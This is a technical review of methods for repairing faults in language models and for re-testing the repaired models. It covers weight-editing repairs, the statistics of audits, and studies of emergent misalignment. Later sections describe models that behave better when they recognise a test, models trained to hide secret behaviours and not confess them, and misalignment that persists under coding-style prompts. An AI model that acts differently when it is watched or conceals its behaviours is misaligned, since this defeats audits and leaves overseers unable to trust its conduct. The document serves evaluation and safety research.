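The inequalities are exact because no further computation follows the output matrix. WARP edits an earlier layer, so it has to approximate. Exactness also requires the output matrix to be separate from the one that embeds input tokens. The standard releases of all five models that Hsu and colleagues tested use one matrix for both, so a repairer has to copy it first or the edit will change $h$ too.

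### Editing in the null space

The second editor, adapted from a fact-editing method called AlphaEdit, changes MLP matrices in the middle and later layers. It steers the MLP's output at the repaired position towards the target token. To protect other text, it collects the inputs that these matrices receive on a neutral corpus and removes any part of the change that would respond to them. If $P$ is the matrix that does the removing and $k$ is a neutral input, then

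$$\Delta W'=\Delta W\,P,\qquad Pk=0$$

Suppose all neutral inputs lie along the first of two axes. A change with the row (0.3, 0.4) then becomes (0, 0.4). It adds nothing for the neutral input (5, 0), but still adds 0.8 for the toxic input (1, 2). If the toxic input also lay along the first axis, the change would add nothing for it either.

After each repair, the editor adds the repaired position's input to a list of inputs that later changes should avoid. The editor protects ordinary text better if the neutral corpus resembles the text the model will process in use.

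### What the certificates cover

Hsu and colleagues give three guarantees, which they call certificates, but only one applies to both editors. It guarantees that each change FORGE keeps can raise the classifier's score for the sentence under repair by at most 0.02. The score doesn't have to fall, and 15 changes could in principle raise it by 0.30. Later repairs to other prompts may alter the sentence again.

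The suppression certificate applies only to the output-matrix editor. It guarantees that the target leads every suppressed token by at least 0.1 at the repaired position. The model may still choose a token that wasn't suppressed, possibly a toxic one from outside the 30 candidates, which is another reason to generate the text again.

A lead of 0.1 is also small, since it makes the target only $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$ times as probable as the toxic token. That is enough if the software always takes the most probable token. If it samples at the usual temperature of 1, and the choice is between these two tokens, it will still pick the toxic one about 47 times in 100.

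The preservation certificate also applies only to the output-matrix editor. It guarantees that the original top token keeps its lead at each protected position. The null-space editor has no guarantee for individual positions. Hsu and colleagues report that the quadratic program always had a solution in their experiments, so both certificates held wherever they applied. None of the three covers a new prompt, even one with the same fault, and Hsu and colleagues leave this to future work.

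### Results on new prompts

Hsu and colleagues repaired five models with up to three billion weights, using a few dozen prompts about gender and sex from HolisticBias, a dataset of descriptions of people. They then tested whether the repairs carried over to 1,886 other prompts. The table shows the fall in the bias score, then the rise in perplexity.

| Model | FORGE, output matrix | FORGE, null space | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
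|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.3%, +7.4% | 94.1%, +3.1% | 76.8%, +26.5% | 92.3%, +407% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0%, +6.9% | 77.5%, +0.4% | 58.1%, +108% | 84.4%, +8,188% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.9%, +6.3% | 77.8%, +0.1% | 56.8%, +20.6% | 87.8%, +3,110% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.0%, +20.4% | 99.5%, +20.0% | −7.3%, +69.4% | 94.3%, +7,438% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4%, +11.9% | 98.7%, +10.5% | 20.7%, +188% | 96.9%, +29,620% |

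FORGE cut bias by 70.4 to 99.5 per cent while raising perplexity by at most about 20 per cent. Full fine-tuning also cut bias sharply, but it ruined the models. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 14 to more than 4,000, so its bias score was low because it no longer produced coherent text.

Only nine of GPT-2's 42 repair prompts needed any change to the weights. FORGE made 17 changes with the output-matrix editor and kept 16. These cut bias by 72.3 per cent on the new prompts, although no certificate guaranteed this, possibly because the edits made a few offensive words less likely everywhere. That would help on new prompts, but it could also keep the model from using those words in a quotation or a medical text. A tester could check this with harmless sentences that need the suppressed words.

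The bias score also needs careful reading. It adds up how far the average toxicity for each group, $T_g$, lies from the average over all groups, $\bar T$:

$$B=\sum_g|\bar T-T_g|$$

For three groups with average toxicity of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18, $B$ is 0.08. Halving all three values halves $B$, although text about the third group is still 1.8 times as toxic as that about the first. Much of FORGE's reduction in bias likewise reflects lower toxicity overall. On GPT-2, the output-matrix editor cut toxicity by 70.9 per cent and bias by 72.3 per cent. On Llama-3.2-1B, it cut toxicity by 87.3 per cent but bias by only 80 per cent, so the remaining toxicity was less evenly spread across groups than before.

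The null-space editor evened out the scores on the Llama models, lowering the bias score from above 0.4 to below 0.01. The bias score would also fall if the repaired model continued every prompt in much the same way, so someone should read the continuations.

The null-space editor did better on GPT-2 and Llama, and the output-matrix editor did better on Qwen. To find out why, Hsu and colleagues switched off MLP layers one at a time and measured how much toxicity fell. It fell most when they switched off a layer about two-thirds of the way up in Llama-3.2-1B, at the edge of the null-space editor's range, and a layer close to the output in Qwen2.5-3B. This fits the editors' results, but Hsu and colleagues report these layer measurements for only two models.

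### How much the comparison proves

The comparison understates how well fine-tuning can work. Hsu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the output matrix, whereas developers usually apply it to attention or MLP matrices. Both fine-tuning methods combined unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the toxic text, with ordinary training on neutral prompts. Neither method used examples of good answers to toxic prompts, but FORGE's editors had a target token. The comparison also leaves out DPO and IRepair.

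Hsu and colleagues addressed one objection by stopping full fine-tuning of GPT-2 once perplexity passed a limit. With the tightest limit, bias fell by 82.6 per cent and perplexity rose by 22.9. Bias fell more than with the output-matrix editor, but perplexity rose about three times as much. The null-space editor did better than fine-tuning on both measures. The run stopped after one pass through the data, so a lower learning rate might have helped. They didn't repeat the test on the larger models, where the collapse was worst.

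Another test on GPT-2 varied the number of repair prompts from 1 to 42. FORGE's results stabilised once it had a modest number of prompts, while LoRA's kept fluctuating. This stability is an advantage for a firm with only a few bad examples. Part of it is built in, though, because FORGE leaves the weights unchanged when a prompt needs no repair, and 33 of the 42 prompts needed none.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether checking each change helps. The check rejected one of the 17 changes on GPT-2, and there was no run without the check for comparison. FORGE's success could come almost entirely from its choice of targets and its protective constraints.

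The choice of grader is a more serious problem. Hsu and colleagues use one symbol for both the classifier that guides the repair and the one behind the bias score, and the only classifier they name is a version of Detoxify. They therefore appear to have used the same program to choose which tokens to suppress, decide which changes to keep, and grade the result on 1,886 new prompts. A repair can then score well by moving the model towards text that the classifier misses, such as polite contempt. Scoring the text with a second classifier and having people read a sample of it would be simple checks.

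FORGE also needs a classifier that can judge unfinished text. This would be difficult for sycophancy, which is hard to recognise even in a finished answer.

### Closed-form repair of code models

Code is easier to check because a developer can run it. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair models that write code for outdated versions of software libraries. In their example, a new release removed the `loop` parameter from the function `wait_for`, but the model still includes it.

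Their method, ASTRA, takes a correct answer and four wordings of the request. Using teacher forcing, it finds every token in the answer that doesn't lead its strongest rival by a set margin. It then changes what selected MLP neurons write. If a neuron has activation $k$ at a failing token, changing its output vector by $\delta$ raises that token's lead by approximately

$$\frac{k\,(c\cdot\delta)}{s}$$

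where $c$ is the adjusted difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, and $s$ is the scale of the model's final normalisation. With $k=2$, $s=4$ and a lead that has to rise by 0.5, $c\cdot\delta$ must equal 1. ASTRA solves one system of linear equations for all the failing tokens together, so it needs no gradient training. The solution is only approximate, because an edit inside the network also affects the normalisation. ASTRA therefore measures the leads again and repeats the calculation, up to ten times.

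Across three models and two benchmarks, the repaired models solved 66.7 per cent of tasks on the first attempt. The unrepaired models solved 20.1 per cent, and the best competing repair method, STAR, solved 48.4 per cent. The advantage held when Gu and colleagues reworded the test prompts. A repair took 2.7 seconds on average. Side effects on unrelated code were small in the two models with eight and nine billion weights, but larger in the model with one billion.

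Gu and colleagues also found little overlap between the neurons that failure attribution picks out and those best able to carry a repair. Of all the neurons on at least one of the two lists, a fraction of 0.15 to 0.20 were on both, which for two lists of 100 means about 26 to 33 shared neurons. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that the place where a fact shows up in a model is a poor guide to where to edit. Choosing neurons by their effect on the failing tokens beat gradient-based choices in three of six settings and did about as well in the other three.

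ASTRA's repeated measurement is still a weaker check than running the code, because teacher forcing misses errors caused by the model's own earlier mistakes. A developer could also run the library's tests and undo any repair whose code fails them.

### When a language model does the editing

A language model can also choose the changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a damaged copy of itself to repair. They had overwritten eight rows of an MLP matrix in layer 30 with random noise, and the copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It could run Python code on the copy's weights and run the copy up to 20 times, but it couldn't use gradients.

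Its first edits targeted the early layers and failed its tests. It then compared the largest weight with the median in each matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. Clipping weights at five times the median made the copy worse, but clipping at 15 times worked. In one test, 16 answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

On 200 held-out mathematics problems, the repaired copy scored 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. Although the editor had worked only with text, the repair also raised average accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the undamaged model's score.

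The repair also clipped weights in 19 healthy matrices, a flaw that the editor's tests didn't reveal. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy scored 55.0 per cent, so the unnecessary clipping had lowered the score by 22 points. The editor had compared its full repair with a copy that solved nothing, so almost any partial repair would have passed. FORGE's check has the same weakness because it compares a change with the current model, not with a smaller change. A repairer can look for this problem by undoing parts of a successful repair and testing again.

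A check can also miss damage if it uses only problems the model already gets wrong. A smaller model, with nine billion weights, tested its edits to itself this way, so the tests could not show whether an edit made it fail problems it had previously solved. The edit it submitted lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5 per cent to zero.

The 27B model also edited its own undamaged weights. In one series of eight sessions, it had to see the result of an extra test on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit an edit. It submitted in three sessions and withdrew in five. The best edit adjusted one setting in every linear-attention layer so that fewer answers ran out of space, which raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Such editing can therefore help a model that has not been deliberately damaged, though unfinished answers are much easier to measure than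 flattery.

These results don't show that the editor has to be a language model. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, compared a language model with simple programs that chose from similar edits, and found that most of the benefit came from the available edits rather than from how they were chosen. They implanted faults in five models with 70 to 500 million weights. On SmolLM2, where accuracy was originally 75.0 per cent, the language model and a fixed recipe both restored it to 74.5. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the language model reached 76.6 per cent and the same recipe 54.2, but another fixed recipe also reached 76.6. With a more complicated fault, the language model and a scripted search tied at 71.25 per cent.

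### Why an implanted fault is easier to repair

Fan and colleagues implanted damage so that they could be certain some permitted weight change would repair it. If an editor can't fix a natural fault, the editor may be poor, or no such change may exist.

But the same design makes the search easier. Adding noise with 20 or 60 times the normal spread of the weights barely changed the model's accuracy, so Fan and colleagues raised the spread to 200 times normal. This increased the largest weight in the eight rows from 0.071 to 10.1, which is easy to find by comparing weight sizes. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves no such marker because it makes many small changes across the network.

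Removing implanted noise does little harm because the model doesn't use it. But a learned fault may share weights with behaviour the repairer wants to keep. For example, the weights that make a model agree with a false claim may also help it accept a valid correction.

Bolla and colleagues' results show how much the type of fault matters. They compared their scripted edits with brief LoRA training on 32 labelled examples, both for faults they implanted directly and for faults caused by bad training or coarse rounding of the weights. The scores are accuracies averaged over five models for the implanted fault and four for the rest.

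| Cause of the fault | Faulty | Scripted edits | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted in attention and MLP | 24.9% | 71.2% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuning on another subject | 34.9% | 35.5% | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuning at too high a learning rate | 60.2% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers | 50.8% | 50.8% | 71.9% |
| Rounding to three or four bits | 37.1% | 38.3% | 57.8% |

The scripted edits nearly restored the original accuracy of 71.9 per cent after implanted damage, but hardly helped with the faults caused by training. LoRA helped with all of them, though some of its gain came from training on the test task. For example, when SmolLM2 had been damaged by training at too high a learning rate, LoRA raised its accuracy to 98.4 per cent, above the 75.0 per cent it had scored before the damage.

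Bolla and colleagues also tried edits of this kind on three models with no added fault. On 96 test prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 45 correct answers to 46 or 47, depending on the examples used to choose the edit. SmolLM2 stayed at 29 or fell to 28, and Pythia fell from 10 to between 5 and 8. If a firm's downloaded model is sycophantic, it learned that fault in training, just as the models in FORGE learned the toxic habits that FORGE reduced. FORGE's results are therefore more relevant to the firm than the recovery of a corrupted copy.

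## How should a repaired model be tested beyond the probes used to repair it?

If a team retests a model with the probes it used for the repair, a better score mainly shows that the model now responds differently to those probes. To find out how the model will behave for users, the team needs test items it didn't use in the repair, and enough of them to tell a real change from chance.

### The same probes on both sides

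Sanchez presents the reuse of probes as a strength. In *Knowledge Fidelity*, he says his package is the first to use the same factual probes both to choose which weights to keep and to detect false beliefs. He uses the phrase "Same probes, both sides" to sum up the design in *rho-eval v2.2*.

Gradient-guided truncation, the denoising option and the steering vectors all depend on audit probes, and Sanchez then scores the results on the same probes. Ordinary truncation to 70 per cent is less affected by this circularity because it doesn't use the probes.

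Testing on new probes matters most after fine-tuning, because a model can memorise its training examples. Sanchez's release pages don't give the source of the training pairs for rho-guided SFT, so it is unclear whether they overlap with the audit probes. Suppose half of the 150 sycophancy probes were also in the training data, and the model now gives the wanted answer on 90 per cent of those but still on only 12 per cent of the rest. The audit score would rise from 0.12 to 0.51, although users would see no change.

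The probes ship as readable files, so a user can check for overlap with them. The user can easily find exact matches after converting the text to lowercase and removing punctuation, then rank the remaining pairs by how many word sequences they share with a probe and read the closest ones. Near-copies are a particular risk with BBQ because its questions were generated from templates, so two questions may differ only in the names.

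### Seven tests, from near to far

Suppose a model withdraws correct factual answers when the user objects without giving a reason. In one example used to repair it, the model has said that Canberra is Australia's capital, the user replies "No, it's Sydney", and the target response politely repeats that it is Canberra. The tests below start with that conversation and become progressively less similar to it.

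| Test | Example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | The training conversation again | The training had an effect |
| Paraphrases | "Pretty sure that's Sydney, mate" | The repair doesn't depend on the exact wording |
| New items, same source | Ankara and Istanbul, in the same style | The repair covers facts outside the repair set |
| Another format | After the objection, the model writes a paragraph about Australia's government | The change reaches the text that users read |
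| Another source | Other people's questions about medicine, history or code | The repair doesn't depend on one author's style or subject |
| Long conversations and tools | After 15 friendly turns, the user asks for a flight to the capital | The model also acts on the right answer |
| Adversarial pressure | The user claims to work for the Australian government, or insists that the model has already agreed | This attacker found few failures in a fixed number of attempts |

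Where the score drops helps to explain what the model learned. If the model defends the answer "Canberra" in any wording but gives up "Ankara", it has probably learned about one city rather than how to handle objections. The paraphrase test can also be hard to pass. In the RESCUE experiments, rewording the problems removed most of the benefit of switching off a circuit in Qwen.

The format test matters because a model can raise its score just by learning the expected form of answer. In Sanchez's own *Contrastive Pretraining Teaches Format Generation, Not Behavioral Knowledge* (2026), a model with seven million weights scored zero on sycophancy after ordinary training. When he put pairs of good and bad behaviour into 5 per cent of the training data, the score rose to 0.513, about what guessing between two options would give. When he allowed only the answer tokens, ordinary models with 3 to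 64 million weights all got exactly 41.0 per cent right. Identical scores at such different sizes suggest that the models followed one fixed rule, such as always choosing the first option. Sanchez concludes that the pairs mainly taught the model to produce answers in the expected form.

A model can also hold information that doesn't reach its written answers. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* used simple classifiers to read the internal states of eight instruction-tuned models. For seven of them, the classifiers scored a right answer higher than a wrong one with a probability of 0.76 to 0.88. Yet the models stated an average confidence of about 95 to 99 per cent, which left little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

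Free text also lets a tester check whether the model applies the answer it defends. Slocum, Minder and colleagues developed such tests for facts that researchers had edited into a model. The tests check whether the model applies the new fact to questions several logical steps away, and whether it maintains the fact when challenged directly or when scrutinising its own answers. They also compare the model's internal representation of the fact with its representation of genuine knowledge. In the Canberra case, a tester could ask which city's airport is closest to the federal parliament. A model that defends Canberra by name but recommends Sydney's airport has only learned to repeat the answer.

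Testing the model on questions from another source matters because sycophancy can spread between subjects during training. *Selective Generalization* describes a model that became more sycophantic in general while learning mathematics. A repair tested only on geography could leave the model sycophantic in other subjects.

A distraction in the prompt can also change the model's behaviour. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* examined a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, an open model, that appeared only when the prompt contained a distractor, so short, clean questions would have missed it. The chance of failure also grows over a long conversation. If the model resists each objection with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it resists ten in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. When the model uses tools, the tester should grade the action it takes, here the destination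 on the flight booking.

A model that never changes its answer would pass all seven tests. Each test therefore needs a matching set of cases in which the user is right. The tester can write a wrong answer into the model's turn, have the user correct it to Canberra, and count how often the model accepts the correction.

Testers also have to run every test on the unrepaired model. Suppose the repair reduces how often the model gives in from 80 to 10 per cent on short questions, and from 30 to 25 per cent in long conversations. A rate of 25 per cent may look acceptable, but it is only five percentage points lower than before the repair, compared with a drop of 70 points on short questions.

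### The toolkit's outside checks

The toolkit runs TruthfulQA MC2 after a repair, but 15 of the audit's factual items derive from TruthfulQA, so the two tests overlap. The overlap is too small to matter much, because even if the score on each of those 15 questions rose by 0.5, the average over all 817 would rise by only 0.009. *rho-eval v2.5.0* adds 150 factual probes labelled "expanded" without giving a source, and a user should check those for overlap too.

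The bigger problem is that nobody in TruthfulQA objects to the model's answer. A similar question about Canberra would show whether the model prefers the right city when nobody objects, which it already did before the repair. MC2 also uses the probabilities of given answers, so it doesn't test the model in another format. Truthfulness benchmarks can contain surface cues, such as true answers that sound more cautious, and a repair that teaches caution could raise the score for that reason. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a page by a University of Utah researcher, offers truthfulness benchmarks from which the researcher has removed such cues.

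Sanchez's example command for MC2 trains each version with two random seeds. With two runs per version, an ordinary t-test needs a difference of 4.3 standard errors to reach the 5 per cent level, compared with about two with many runs. The test could therefore miss a fairly large effect.

Fidelity-Bench, the toolkit's pressure test, measures behaviour closer to the fault. It tests 40 claims in each of three areas, at six levels of pressure. Its main weakness is a floor effect, which led to 78 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's probes being classed as "unbreakable". The figure for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is only 55 per cent, yet Qwen gets a B and Llama an F. Sanchez wants future versions to separate resilient models from "pre-collapsed" ones.

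An invented example with 120 claims shows how the separation could work. It assumes that pressure never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked neutrally | 100 | 10 |
| Still right under pressure | 66 | 4 |
| Unchanged by pressure | 86 of 120 (72%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Kept, out of those right at first | 66% | 40% |

Model A does better in the last row, which counts only answers that were correct at the start. Model B looks more robust if the tester counts all unchanged answers, because that count includes answers that were wrong from the start, and these make up most of Model B's total.

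The same effect can make a harmful repair look successful. Suppose a repair lowers the neutral score from 0.82 to 0.60 and the score under pressure from 0.66 to 0.55. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.16 to 0.05, even though the repaired model does worse in both conditions. A team should always report the neutral score next to the gap.

The published figures for Qwen may only be illustrative. All 12 scores in the table end in two zeros, and the 31 per cent "unbreakable" rate for popular beliefs doesn't give a whole number of probes out of 40, though it would be possible if the toolkit counts each level of pressure separately.

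### How many items are enough?

Qwen's sycophancy score of 18 out of 150 is 12 per cent, but another 150 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. Wilson's formula gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. With $\hat p$ for the measured share, $n$ for the number of items and $z=1.96$ for a 95 per cent interval, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

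For 18 out of 150, the interval runs from 7.7 to 18.2 per cent.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in 150 trials is $(1-p)^{150}$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is 1.98 per cent, so a model that passes all 150 trials could still have a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. If users of a service make 10,000 unfounded objections a day, that rate would produce almost 200 failures a day. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a failure gives a close estimate of this upper limit. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

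Showing that a repair did no harm usually takes the most items. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of arithmetic questions right and the team wants to rule out a loss of two points. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of approving a repair that loses two points, and wants an 80 per cent chance of approving one that loses nothing. If each version of the model gets its own questions, the number for each is

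$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.9\times 0.1}{0.02^2}\approx 2{,}800$$

Giving both versions the same questions reduces this number, because most answers won't change. If a share $d$ of the answers changes from right to wrong or the reverse, and the repair does no real harm, the number becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{0.02^2}$$

With 4 per cent of answers changing, about 620 questions are enough. A small pilot run can provide an estimate of $d$.

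Pairing also helps to judge small improvements. In Sanchez's layer-freezing experiment, the sycophancy score rose by four probes out of 150. The evidence for a real gain would be strongest if four answers improved and none got worse. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction 12.5 per cent of the time. If six improved and two got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur 29 per cent of the time. The gain could easily be due to chance. Even with no losses, at least six answers would have to improve to bring this probability below 5 per cent.

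Sanchez acknowledges that his probe sets have limited power to detect subtle shifts, though he considers Spearman correlation robust to small samples. Spearman correlation is robust to extreme values, but its estimates are still imprecise when the sample is small. The rho of 0.746 for factual probes is based on 20 probes, and its approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.43 to 0.90.

Running the same prompt many times doesn't fully make up for having few prompts. Goodfire used 120 prompts and ran each 100 times, which measures the rate on each prompt well. But 12,000 answers to 120 prompts aren't 12,000 independent tests. If $m$ answers come from each of $k$ prompts, and $r$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of tests is

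$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

With $r=0.5$, this is about 240. Once a tester has a few answers per prompt, writing new prompts is a better use of time.

Written answers need a judge, whose mistakes affect the rate. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the judge will report 13.5. A team that has measured both error rates by hand can work back from the reported rate $q$:

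$$p=\frac{q-0.05}{0.90-0.05}$$

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, the page for a Python auditing package, warns about this and describes an option to repeat each audit and measure how stable the results are.

### Seeds, repeated attempts and fixed criteria

Testing a repaired model on more items gives a better measurement of that model, but checking whether the method would work again requires repeating the repair with more random seeds. A firm that deploys a single model mostly needs more items, whereas a researcher who claims that a method works needs both.

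Choosing the best of several seeds biases its score upward. If the scores of five runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of three points, the best run will beat the average by about 3.5 points. The team can still deploy that run, but should measure its score again on new items.

The same problem affects the steering results, where Sanchez reports the best of 48 settings for each behaviour. The rise in the sycophancy score from 0.120 to 0.413 is too large for selection to explain, but selection could explain the best bias result, a rise from 0.773 to 0.810, or about 11 questions out of 300. Suppose each setting changed 30 answers, and each change was equally likely to be good or bad. The standard deviation of the net change would be 5.5 questions, and the best of 48 independent settings would gain about 12 questions on average. Many of the settings use the same vector at different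 strengths, so they aren't fully independent and the expected gain would be somewhat smaller.

Testing many behaviours increases the risk of a false alarm. If a repair affects none of eight behaviours, and each of eight independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect anyway, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by eight corrects for this.

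If a repair must pass a separate limit for every behaviour, testing more behaviours makes a harmless repair more likely to be rejected. It doesn't make a harmful repair more likely to be approved, because one failure is enough to reject it. A harmless repair with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of eight tests has only a 17 per cent chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80 per cent requires a 97 per cent chance on each test. For a two-point limit with 4 per cent of answers changing, this means about 1,270 paired questions per behaviour instead of 620. A small team should therefore choose a few behaviours and test each with enough questions, rather than spread too few questions over a long list.

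All these calculations are valid only if the team chose its criteria before seeing the results. Otherwise it can keep adjusting a repair until it passes. If a team tries ten useless repairs and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The held-out set also stops being held out once the team uses its results to improve the next attempt. The team therefore needs one test set for development and another that it uses only for the final decision.

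### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Tidy questions, implausible names and tools that return suspiciously convenient results can reveal a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit will underestimate the fault.

Awareness wouldn't matter much for a comparison if it affected both versions of the model equally, but repair can change it. Repair examples often look like test items, so training may teach the model to behave well on prompts of that kind and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged. Suppose a model gives in to 5 per cent of unfounded objections when it recognises a test and 40 per cent when it doesn't:

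| | Tests recognised | Rate in the audit | Rate with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 60% | 19% | 40% |
| After the repair | 90% | 8.5% | 40% |

The audit shows that the repair removed more than half of the fault, but users notice no improvement. This can happen without any intention to deceive if the model has learned to give a particular kind of answer to prompts that look like tests.

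In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues built models that behave safely in tests but remain vulnerable when someone intervenes in their internal representations. They call the difference between the safe behaviour and the internal vulnerability the audit gap. They created these models deliberately, so their experiments show that the gap is possible, but not how common it is after an ordinary repair. Most users also can't make this kind of intervention.

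Asking a model about its own behaviour is an unreliable test. Anthropic tried it on models that, like those in *AuditBench*, had secret behaviours and were trained not to confess them. The models still had the behaviours but confessed on only about 1 to 2 per cent of held-out prompts. To measure the behaviours, Anthropic generated new scenarios that could trigger them and had a language model score the answers from 1 to 10.

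Neither experiment measures how far evaluation awareness distorts a re-audit, so a team has to estimate this for its own model. It can take real conversations in which users objected to a correct answer, remove personal details, and write an artificial version of each. If the repair helps much more on the artificial versions, the audit is probably too optimistic. The team can also show the model a mixture of both and ask which are tests. If the model can't tell them apart when asked, it is less likely to treat them differently, though it still might. Petri 2.0's realism check serves a similar purpose for conversations that another model writes.

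### A re-audit for a small team

This plan is for the Canberra fault in a downloaded model with about seven billion weights. The numbers are starting points, and a team should adjust them based on how much harm a failure could cause.

1. Write down the criteria before the repair. For example, the repaired model may give in on at most 20 per cent of unfounded objections, it must accept valid corrections about as often as before, and it may lose no more than two points on each of three protected abilities. Record the grading instructions and the number of items as well.
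2. Ask someone who isn't working on the repair to write 400 factual questions with objections, using several subjects and styles. Check them against the training pairs for overlap. Set aside 100 for development and seal the rest.
3. Run the unrepaired model on the sealed questions without objections and replace those it gets wrong, so that 300 questions remain on which it has a correct answer to defend. Someone outside the repair should do this too.
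4. Train the repair with at least three seeds and choose one run using the development questions. Export the model in the form that users will get, including any rounding of the weights, and use that file for all later tests.
5. Open the sealed set and let both versions write their answers. To meet the 20 per cent limit with the top of the 95 per cent interval, the repaired model may give in on at most 46 of the 300 questions. Check that it still gets the questions right when nobody objects.
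6. Run 150 conversations in which the user correctly points out a mistake. Compare both versions on the same conversations.
7. Test each protected ability with about 1,000 questions that a program can grade. If 4 per cent of answers change, this gives a harmless repair about an 80 per cent chance of passing all three limits.
8. Run 50 long conversations and 50 tasks with tools, half of them adapted from real use. Then have one person spend a day trying to make each version give in, with the same number of attempts for both. These tests are too small for precise rates, but they can reveal a serious failure.
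9. Have two people grade 100 to 200 of the written answers without knowing which version produced them. Use their grades to estimate the judge's error rates, and run the judge twice on the whole set to see how often its verdicts change.
10. Apply the criteria as written. If the repair fails, the team may study the sealed questions to find out why, but it then needs new ones for the next attempt.
11. After release, review a random sample of real conversations every week, with users' permission, and count how often the model gives up a correct answer. Keep the old model available until the sample is large enough to check the 20 per cent limit again.

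## Have repairs held up when tested widely?

Some repairs have worked on tests very different from the examples used to make them, though they often left part of the fault in place. FORGE's repairs worked on 1,886 separate prompts, but these came from the same dataset as its repair set. Other studies have tested repairs more widely by changing the subject, format, conversation length or model size.

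### Emergent misalignment and its repair

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on Python tasks answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

In a study at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

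$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature and $a_i$ is its activity. For any one token, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 whose average activity had risen after the harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each and kept the ten with the strongest effect. Adding one of these to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour.

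The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its original training text. They think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens an unpleasant character because this makes the bad advice more probable, and that the character's other habits are strengthened too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 per cent, and lowered it in misaligned models to near its original rates.

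If one character causes the whole fault, a small repair could have wide effects. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on about 120 correct answers and tested it on 44 prompts about money, health, politics and other subjects outside programming. Misaligned answers made up 0.1 per cent of the total (a single ambiguous case) after fine-tuning on secure code, and 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on correct health advice.

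The model repaired with secure code wrote less insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original subject reverses the harmful fine-tuning more fully, while training in another subject mainly stops the fault from spreading. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some hadn't returned to normal after 180 training steps.

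### Testing in the context that caused the fault

None of those 44 prompts resembled the coding tasks that had caused the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that did. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary chat answers. They asked the model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, first without a system prompt and then with one that told it to format its answer as a Python string.

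They also tried mixing the insecure code and the chat answers in one training set, which others had proposed as a way to prevent the fault. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Training | No system prompt | Coding-style system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 chat answers | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o | Mix with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
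| GPT-4o | Mix with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mix with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mix with 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

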